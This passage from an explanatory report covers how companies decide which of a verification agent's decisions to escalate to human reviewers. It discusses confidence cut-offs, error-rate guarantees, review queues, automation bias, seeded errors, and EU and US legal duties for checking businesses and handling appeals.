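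Some cases should go to a person whatever their score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A map company might always escalate a type of business the agent has never handled, a report that a hospital has closed, or a case where two reliable sources conflict. These rules are crude, but they work where the estimates are weakest, because a new category has no labelled examples to calibrate on.

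### A formal checker

A formal checker calculates the answer exactly instead of using another model's judgment. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents one for loan covenants, which lenders check every quarter. A covenant might require, for example, that a borrower's debt not exceed three times its earnings. Language models are least accurate in the cases that matter most, when the borrower is just over the limit. A 70-billion-parameter model answered 52.2% of questions correctly in those cases, compared with 94.6% when the borrower had plenty of room.

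FormaFin uses a small model to translate each clause of a loan agreement into a logical formula once. A solver, a program that evaluates such formulas exactly, then applies the formula to each quarter's figures. During training, the solver tests each formula just inside, at and just outside every limit in the clause. For a limit of 3.0, the formula must allow a borrower at 2.94 or 3.0 to comply, but not one at 3.06. FormaFin checks another model's analysis by comparing that model's answer with the solver's and flagging any difference.

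Hall and Eiers checked seven models this way on 2,527 questions about 143 covenants. The checker caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of each model's errors and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. The lowest rate, 95.6%, was for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which answered 97% of the questions correctly. That works out to about 76 wrong answers, of which the checker caught all but three or four, and about 140 correct answers wrongly flagged. Few confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones this well. A person reviewing the flagged answers would see about 8% of the total, and a third of those would be wrong.

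The formula itself can be wrong, so Hall and Eiers train two translators separately and use the solver to check whether their formulas are equivalent. The formulas matched for 132 of the 143 covenants, and accuracy on those was 98.4%. Accuracy was 38.4% on the other 11, which go to an analyst. With translators built from different model families, the formulas matched for only 78–79% of covenants, but accuracy on questions about those covenants was at least 99.9%, so a lender can choose between more automation and fewer errors.

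These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The reference answers come from two language models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the test kept only the clauses on which the two agreed, which tend to be simple. Accuracy was 88.8% on clauses with changing dates or conditions, compared with 96.3% on the rest. The checker also doesn't verify the borrower's figures. It suits rules that can be written as a formula, such as an income limit for a benefit, but not questions of fact, such as whether a café has closed.

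### Guaranteeing an error limit

A company may want a promise that no more than, say, 2% of auto-cleared cases are wrong. Choosing the loosest cut-off that met this limit in a labelled sample doesn't guarantee this, because some cut-offs meet it by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) solves the problem for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Its method starts with the strictest cut-off, counts the errors among labelled cases that pass it, and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. It then loosens the cut-off a little and repeats these steps, stopping before this upper bound exceeds the limit.

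In a hypothetical example, 350 labelled cases pass a cut-off and three of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.9%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is 1.9%, so the cut-off meets a 2% limit but not a 1.5% limit.

Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled cases and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with people on text summaries. The method met the target in 90.8% of the splits, as designed, and decided 55.7% of the cases. Taking GPT-4's own probabilities at face value met the target in 42% of splits, and choosing the loosest cut-off that worked in GPT-4's sample met it in 47.5%.

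*Conformal risk control* is a related method with a simpler formula. As *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, states it, the method picks the loosest setting for which

(total loss on the labelled cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled cases and α is the limit. If the loss is 1 for each case that is both auto-cleared and wrong, 999 labelled cases and a 1% limit allow nine such errors. The limit then applies to the share of *all* cases. At a 70% automation rate, 1% of all cases is 1.4% of the auto-cleared ones. The promise is also weaker than Jung and colleagues', because it holds on average over all the labelled samples the company might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that the cut-off from one particular sample can exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem.

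No method can make a poor agent good without escalating cases. If the agent's overall error rate is μ and the limit for auto-cleared cases is α, Kotte shows that the company must escalate at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its cases. For the map company, with μ at 3.7% and a 1% limit, that minimum is 2.7%, or about 270 cases. Reaching it would take a perfect ranking that escalated only errors. With the three groups in the example, the company has to escalate 3,000 cases to meet the same limit, so almost all of its review work comes from not knowing which cases are wrong.

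All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Technically, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Small changes may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set the cut-off using answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Larger changes break the guarantees. Kotte found that 15 of 25 cut-offs set on earlier data exceeded the limit on later data, as did 14 of 16 applied to a different dataset. Adjusting the cut-off as results arrived reduced the 15 failures to one but didn't help with the 14 on the different dataset.

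Fraudsters change their behaviour on purpose, which is worse than drift. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged test cases in the most damaging order it could construct. A fixed cut-off exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 settings, and standard conformal risk control exceeded its limit in four. The paper's own method never exceeded its limit, but it acted on no cases in nine of the settings.

The guarantee can fail without triggering an alert, though there may be symptoms. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studied a method that lists every answer in which it has enough confidence. On data from a different source, the list was empty for at least 96% of inputs, when it should rarely have been. For a map company, a sudden jump in the escalation rate could be a similar warning, but the rate won't jump if a change leaves the agent wrong but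 still confident.

### Confident errors

In the invented example, 70 of the 130 remaining errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so better reviewers can't catch them. Such errors can be common even with a high confidence cut-off. Among the web-research agents' failures, 24% had a stated confidence of at least 90%, and 54% had at least 80%.

The company also tends not to learn about these errors, since people label only the cases that the software escalates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of duplicate listings but gets the first 20 right, which has a 12% chance. Software that relies on the record so far starts auto-clearing duplicates, gets no more labels for them and never corrects its estimate.

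Their remedy is to use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results. After 20 correct decisions out of 20, the error rate could still be about 14%, so the software keeps sending cases to a person. With the map company's error-rate cut-off of 1.4%, the agent would need about 215 correct decisions in a row before it could handle duplicates alone. Once it does, auditing a sample of the cases it clears supplies the missing labels.

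### When the queue outgrows the staff

Escalating 3,000 cases at 100 seconds each takes 83 hours of review a month. Having 83 hours available isn't quite enough, because cases arrive unevenly. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, applies a standard queueing formula. For one reviewer it reduces to

average wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ),

where μ is now the number of cases the reviewer can finish in an hour, λ is the number that arrive and ρ = λ ÷ μ is the share of her time in use. At 36 cases an hour, the average wait is under two minutes when she is busy half the time, 15 minutes at 90% and nearly three hours at 99%. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

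The company then has to hire, escalate less or refuse cases until someone can look at them. *SARC* points out that letting the agent's decision stand whenever no reviewer is free switches escalation off exactly when the load is highest. Limiting reviewers' hours protects them from overload but doesn't prevent delays for applicants. As *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so if they clear 3,000 cases a month, a backlog of 1,500 means a wait of two weeks.

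If the map company escalates fewer cases, it should keep the reviews that save the most. With time for only 2,000 reviews, it would check all the 20% cases and half the 5% ones, leaving 170 errors. The 1,000 skipped reviews would have cost about $560 and prevented $2,000 of errors, so hiring reviewers is better if the shortage lasts. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on both how likely an error is and whether a reviewer can fix it. For example, a second look won't help if the only evidence is a three-year-old photograph.

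Saketos and colleagues raise the risk cut-off for human review as the backlog grows. Their rule counts the delay each review causes for later cases as part of its cost. In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account reduced costs when experts fell behind and made no difference when they kept up.

Long queues may also make reviewers less careful. Most of these models assume that people are always right and never tire, and *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) lists the omission of fatigue as a gap in its own model. If a heavier load cut the map company's catch rate from 80% to 60%, the same 3,000 reviews would leave 190 errors instead of 130.

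An agent can make an overloaded team slower. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that an agent relieves the team only if reviewing its work and fixing the missed errors that come back takes less human time than handling the cases by hand. Even when the average human time per case falls, waits can get longer, because a few botched cases return needing long repairs and delay the cases behind them.

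## Making human review catch the agent's errors

Escalation depends on reviewers noticing when the agent is wrong, and so does Stripe's arrangement, in which a person answers every question. In the invented place-check example, reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they see. If they caught only 30%, the map company would pay for the same 83 hours of review a month but be left with 280 errors instead of 130. Reviewers with either catch rate might satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

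### Trusting the agent too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a reviewer follows wrong advice. She might mark a café as closed because the agent recommends it, although the café's website is still taking bookings. In an *error of omission*, she misses a problem that the agent did not flag, such as a duplicate record for the café. People are especially likely to skip their own check when under mental strain, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises.

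In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most endangered their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of badly aligned incentives with 27%. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often reviewers miss errors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the newspaper that the risk is greater when a model is usually right: "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error."

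### Attention when errors are rare

The best evidence for Hall's point comes from experiments in which people search pictures for an object. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when they read them in a set where cancer was common.

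How well people spot a particular type of target also seems to depend on how often that type appears. Players of an airport-security game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at spotting wrong phone numbers may therefore still miss a forged licence if she sees only one a year.

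Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true increase in reluctance may be smaller than the average. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, where they attribute most misses in a 60-person experiment to wandering attention. Reviewers who are reluctant to report errors need a reason to expect them, but shorter sessions or more varied work may be what distracted reviewers need.

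Escalation helps reviewers catch errors because errors are less rare among the cases they see. In the invented example, the agent is wrong on 3.7% of all checks but on 10% of the 3,000 it escalates. Reviewing everything would add 7,000 cases, of which only 1% are wrong. The earlier comparison assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors under both policies, which probably makes reviewing everything look more effective than it would be.

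### People reviewing a model's work

The percentages above don't carry over to checking an agent's reasoning, which is a different task from finding a gun in a picture. In a closer test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automated check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that passing did not guarantee correct code.

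Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so the rarity of errors can't explain this result. Many participants apparently took the passed check as sufficient evidence that the code was correct.

A visible failure did not keep participants alert for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

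In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos did little better, catching 44% of planted errors and objecting to 10% of correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it overlooked something. For place checks, this suggests that reviewers will find it easier to reject bad evidence than to notice that the agent never looked at the café's social media page.

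### Where people and models do better together

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and models working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination can beat both when each handles the cases it is better at.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the final decisions on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini between an AI fact-checker and people. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. That answer was final if confidence was above 62%. People recruited online decided the other 280 sentences by majority vote.

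| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, and the gain came entirely from giving them the cases where they were more accurate.

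The last row probably overstates the benefit of showing evidence. It comes from a later experiment open to people who had already practised. In a still later round, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combination reached 90.3% with no evidence from the AI. The researchers also chose a cut-off that worked best on these same sentences. Even so, the study is good evidence for escalating by confidence when a company has verified that its reviewers are better on the escalated cases.

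### Designing the review

The reviewer can record her own decision before she sees the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that, in earlier research, this reduced over-reliance but also made good advice less useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw a model's top two answers, while others answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. When the model was right, those who saw its answers scored 25 percentage points higher. When it was wrong, the groups' scores did not differ significantly, even though the paper reports that people often adopted the model's wrong answers.

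The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's output. They changed 17% of their ratings when the output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error, so people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. Deciding before seeing the agent's recommendation also takes longer than confirming it. A map company could require this step only for closures, where a wrong approval does the most harm, and send any disagreement between the reviewer and the agent to a second person.

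There is stronger evidence on what to show reviewers. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the AI fact-checker's work on the 280 uncertain sentences. Search results and word-for-word quotations with links raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that was not significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers where it was wrong. Once reviewers had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and a full file with a verdict and confidence score reduced their accuracy. A company should therefore repeat this comparison as its reviewers gain experience.

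A reviewer of the café report would see the farewell post, its date and a link, but no paragraph arguing that the café has closed. A dated post takes seconds to check, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone.

A log of the agent's steps is less useful. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants, people supervised a web-browsing agent that displayed every step. Ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering food believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, when it held only two. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and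 did best with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them. The third study tested an interface built around requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Limits on cases per hour make sense mainly because hurried reviewers have little choice but to approve. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the defect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing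 people to answer more slowly did not help in one set of picture-search experiments. A limit below the map company's 36 cases an hour would give reviewers time to open the links but would not ensure that they did.

A second reviewer is more promising for high-stakes cases. When Jain and colleagues showed the evidence to people working separately, individuals were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences and a majority vote was right on 84.5%. The picture-search experiments that tried slowing people's answers also had two people search together, which didn't help, and other studies disagree about whether double reading reduces misses of rare targets. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer.

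The cost rule from the previous section shows which cases are worth a second review. Suppose a second reviewer in the invented example catches 80% of errors, including 80% of those the first reviewer missed. For a case with a 20% chance of error, the second review saves 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.80 × $50, or $1.60, and costs $0.56. For a case with a 5% chance, it saves only $0.40. The company should double-check the 1,000 riskiest cases but not the next 2,000. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second review saves less.

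Finally, a reviewer needs the power to stop a wrong decision and no reason to fear using it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the action. A map company can test its gate by having a reviewer reject a trial request to mark a café as closed, then checking whether the map still shows the café as open.

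The evidence on penalties for reviewers is indirect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. A company that counts every overruling of the agent against a reviewer's productivity discourages her from rejecting its errors. It can instead judge her on whether her decisions were correct, and count the time she spends on a justified rejection as normal work.

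### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a case whose answer is known to be wrong, which a company mixes into the review queue without telling reviewers which case it is. Many countries require airports to use a version of this. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

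The map company could test reviewers on 50 past cases where the agent was wrong and a phone call or visit later established the truth. Reviewers would get the agent's original file and recommendation, and software would keep their answers out of the live map. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they catch 40 of the 50 errors. Their measured catch rate is then 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 67% to 89%. The extra reviews take 83 minutes and cost $28.

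The 3,000 escalated cases contain 300 errors, and reviewers would miss between 33 and 99 of them across that interval. Adding the 70 errors in auto-cleared cases brings the total missed to between 103 and 169. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 250 seeded errors, or five months at this rate.

As with testing the agent, a small random sample of ordinary cases contains too few errors to measure accurately what share of them reviewers catch. A high rate of agreement with the agent doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention either. Suppose two reviewers never reverse a correct decision. The first checks phone numbers, where the agent is wrong 2.5% of the time, and catches 80% of its errors. The second checks closures, where the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and catches 20%. Both accept 98% of the agent's decisions. If each were given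 50 seeded errors, the first would catch about 40 and the second about 10, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Seeding also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. If they correct 240 real errors in a month and catch 80% of the seeded ones, the queue probably contained 240 ÷ 0.8 = 300 real errors, of which they missed 60. This works only if seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the seeded errors are too obvious, such as a café with an address in the sea, reviewers will catch a larger share of them than of real errors, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

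Frequent seeding may improve attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 81 students, adding 50 trials with known targets to 150 ordinary trials raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4% without increasing false alarms. The researchers think the extra targets made students expect targets more often. In another experiment, detection didn't improve for a letter that never appeared in the added trials, so seeding only wrong phone numbers probably won't make reviewers better at spotting false closures.

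The map company's 50 seeded errors among 3,000 cases are probably too few to have this effect. Matching the experiment's ratio would take 1,000 seeded errors a month and cost about $560. To pay for itself, the change would have to raise the catch rate by nearly four percentage points. The students' catch rate rose by almost six points, but their task was searching for letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The case for seeding errors is much stronger as a way to measure the catch rate than as a way to raise it.

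Reviewers should learn immediately when they miss a seeded error, but giving them feedback on every case could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward reporting nothing when they got feedback after each item, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. The students in Becker's experiments got feedback only on the extra trials. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends sharing seeding results anonymously with the whole team, so that everyone learns which errors reviewers miss.

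The queue also needs some known-correct cases to measure false alarms. In the invented example, 2,700 of the 3,000 escalated decisions are correct. If reviewers objected to 10% of these, as the teaching experts did, and reversed every decision they objected to, they would create 270 errors while fixing 240.

### Harder cases and fading skill

Automation takes away the cases that reviewers find easiest. In the DeepMind study, a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6% of all sentences but on only 71.3% of those left to people. A company that measured its reviewers' accuracy before introducing the agent will therefore overestimate their accuracy on escalated cases unless it measures again.

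Reviewers also learn from easy cases. New reviewers learn what a normal café record looks like by checking hundreds, and experienced ones stay in practice the same way. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as one of the "ironies of automation" that people who no longer do the routine work lose the experience they need when the machine fails. One of the 12 AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

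Their experiment suggests that knowledge of the underlying task matters more than familiarity with agents. Participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the percentages are imprecise, but they give companies a reason to be wary of replacing experienced checkers with people who know only how to operate the agent.

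The map company can preserve these skills by having reviewers do some ordinary checks without the agent's file. New staff could start with these before they review the agent's work. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but the company will need people who can still do the whole check if the agent fails or a new kind of case appears.

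## Meeting legal duties and handling appeals

A map company can usually choose whether to check that a café has closed, but laws require marketplaces and banks to check the businesses they deal with. An agent can do most of this research, though some of these laws require a person to make the final decision or handle the appeal.

### Sellers on EU marketplaces

Article 30 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to online marketplaces since February 2024. It covers medium and large marketplaces, according to CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*, guidance from Ireland's consumer regulator. Before a trader may sell to consumers, the marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account details and any trade register number, along with a promise to sell only lawful products. It must then make "best efforts" to assess whether this information is reliable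 and complete. Under the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it can do this by consulting free official online databases or by asking the trader for supporting documents from reliable sources.

An agent can satisfy this duty if it uses those sources, such as the trade register. Finding the same address in three commercial directories probably does not count. The Act's preamble says marketplaces need not carry out costly investigations or disproportionate visits. Even so, a marketplace would struggle to argue that it had made its best effort if it knew from its own tests that its agent accepts forged documents.

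CCPC explains that if a marketplace later has reason to doubt a trader's details, it must ask the trader to correct them and suspend the trader if no correction arrives. An agent that rechecks existing traders therefore needs to contact them before it suspends anyone.

The marketplace must store the information securely until six months after its contract with the trader ends, then delete it. An agent's logs can contain copies of identity documents, so the marketplace has to delete those logs too. Article 30 does not require the marketplace to record how it did the check, but the law firm Freshfields advises marketplaces to document their work thoroughly in case a regulator asks. A useful record of an agent's check would include the dated register result, the decision and the agent's version.

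### Sellers on US marketplaces

The INFORM Consumers Act (15 U.S.C. § 45f) covers sellers of new or unused goods who make at least 200 sales worth at least $5,000 in total over 12 months. Once a seller reaches that threshold, the marketplace has ten days to collect bank, tax and contact details and another ten days to verify them. At least once a year, it must also ask the seller to confirm that the details are current.

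Under the Act, to "verify" information means to reliably determine that it is valid, belongs to the seller or someone acting for the seller, and is neither misappropriated nor falsified. The marketplace may choose its methods, so it can use an agent. But checking only that the name on a tax document matches the application does not meet this standard, because the seller could have stolen the document from a real business. The Act presumes that information in a government-issued tax document is correct, but only if the document is valid, so the agent still has to check for forgeries.

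The deadline also limits how many cases a marketplace can send to human reviewers. A two-week review backlog, like the one in the earlier queueing example, would miss the ten-day deadline even if every decision were right. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act with the states, has put the penalty at $50,120 per violation.

The Act sets no retention period, but a marketplace needs dated records to prove that it met each deadline. The marketplace may not use data collected solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose, unless another law requires it. Using the data to test the agent that verifies sellers is arguably part of complying, but using sellers' tax documents to train a model for another product is not.

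### Bank customers and their owners

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks, payment firms and some other businesses to identify each customer and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, they must also find its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. EU member states currently apply a directive through national law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will replace most of these national rules from 10 July 2027.

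Under the new regulation, anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, is a beneficial owner. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a restaurant chain. Her indirect share is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%, so the bank must identify her. Ordinary code can do the multiplication once an agent has extracted the shareholdings. Control is harder to establish, because a person with no shares may still have the power to appoint the directors.

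A bank can pay a vendor to do much of this work but remains fully liable for the vendor's acts and omissions. It cannot outsource the decision to take on a customer. The new regulation also sets conditions on automated and AI-based decisions. A decision to accept or refuse a customer needs "meaningful human intervention", and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Stripe's arrangement, in which an employee answers every question, fits this rule much better than clearing new customers automatically would.

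The bank must keep the documents and information from its checks for five years after the relationship ends or after it refuses the customer. If it has reported a customer to the authorities as suspicious, it must not tell that customer about the report, so software that drafts explanations must not have access to such reports.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. Closing a seller's account could easily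 be significant enough to count, while changing a phone number on a map normally would not.

The right under Article 22 belongs to people, including sole traders, whose business has no separate legal identity, but not to companies. If an agent refuses two florists, one trading in her own name and the other through a limited company, only the first can invoke Article 22 against the refusal. A marketplace could give applicants different rights based on their legal form, but one appeal process for everyone is simpler and avoids misclassifying applicants.

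Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans, and it argued that only the lenders made decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned two separate organisations, but similar reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation that reviewers nearly always accept. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had treated Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts as automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic. Testing reviewers with seeded errors gives a company evidence that they can and do change decisions.

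Article 22 remains unchanged, although the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The digital rights network EDRi found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. In June, the Council presidency's list of GDPR changes had no item on automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October but still had to negotiate with Parliament, which had not yet agreed its own. On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

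### Reasons and complaints for businesses

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation gives some protection to companies that use marketplaces and similar services to reach consumers. Under Article 4, a platform that restricts or suspends a business must give its reasons by the time the decision takes effect. If it is ending the service altogether, it must normally give its reasons 30 days in advance. The reasons must refer to specific facts and to a ground in the platform's terms, so a message that "our system could not verify your business" would not be enough.

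Article 11 requires all but small platforms to run a free complaint system and to answer each complaint individually within a reasonable time. These rights protect businesses already on the platform. New applicants depend on the Digital Services Act, which lets traders complain if a marketplace refuses or suspends them under Article 30. That Act also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids making them solely by automated means. In the EU, a marketplace could use an agent like the one Du and colleagues tested to prepare seller appeals, but not to decide them alone.

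The Digital Omnibus would also change the platform-to-business regulation. The Commission proposed repealing it but keeping Articles 4 and 11 until the end of 2032. A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) deletes other articles but keeps these two with no end date. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation* that Parliament's legal affairs committee opposes the repeal. As with the GDPR, the existing rules apply until the negotiators finish.

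A café owner whose map listing is wrong may not be able to use either complaint system. If she trades in her own name, the GDPR probably gives her a separate right to have the listing corrected as inaccurate personal data.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it from running. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The experiments in the previous section showed that whether such oversight catches errors depends on how the review is designed.

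Most business verification is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists the relevant high-risk uses, and checking that a shop is open or that a company exists is not among them. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. The loan category covers people's creditworthiness, so it can include a sole trader's application but not a company's. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Annex III also excludes comparing a person's face with their passport photograph to confirm their identity.

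A public agency is more likely to be affected, because Annex III covers deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. An agent that only prepares a file for a caseworker may be exempt from the high-risk category because its task is preparatory, but not if it profiles people.

These rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the data package, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* links that date to Annex III systems.

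### A workable appeal process

A good appeal process starts before the decision takes effect, if waiting is safe. The map company could email the café's verified owner that it is about to mark the café as closed and give her three days to reply. It should also try a second channel, since her email address may be outdated. But a marketplace that finds a seller taking money for goods that don't exist should immediately suspend the account and notify the seller.

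The notice should tie each reason to evidence the recipient can respond to. A recipient who reads "The company register listed your company as dissolved on 3 March" knows which document to send. Software should fill in these reasons from the evidence stored with the decision, because a model that writes the explanation afterwards may produce a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal. The company can keep some fraud signals confidential, but it still needs to give enough facts for an honest applicant to respond.

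A person who has not seen the agent's verdict should then decide the case from the original evidence and whatever the applicant has added. A reviewer who knows the case is an appeal will also know that the application was refused. The company can hide this by mixing appeals with ordinary cases, some of them approved, and labelling the applicant's letter as additional information. The reviewer should also be able to get new evidence, for instance by phoning the café.

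Finally, the company needs a deadline for deciding appeals and a rule for cases that miss it. The EU laws require only that platforms handle complaints in a timely way or within a reasonable time, so a company might choose ten days. Overdue cases should go to a manager rather than succeed automatically, because otherwise fraudsters could win by flooding the queue. While a closure is disputed, the map can show the café as open if there is recent evidence of trading. When an appeal succeeds, the company should correct any copies of the record it has sent to partners, or its agent may later find the old error there.

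### Why overturned appeals undercount false rejections

Companies can easily count overturned appeals, but many people whose claims an agent wrongly rejects never appeal. Some don't know about the decision, like the Maryland restaurant owner who learned from callers that Google had listed his business as closed. Others join a competing marketplace or decide an appeal isn't worth the time.

Suppose a marketplace refuses 300 sellers, 75 of them wrongly. (These figures are invented and separate from the monthly place checks.)

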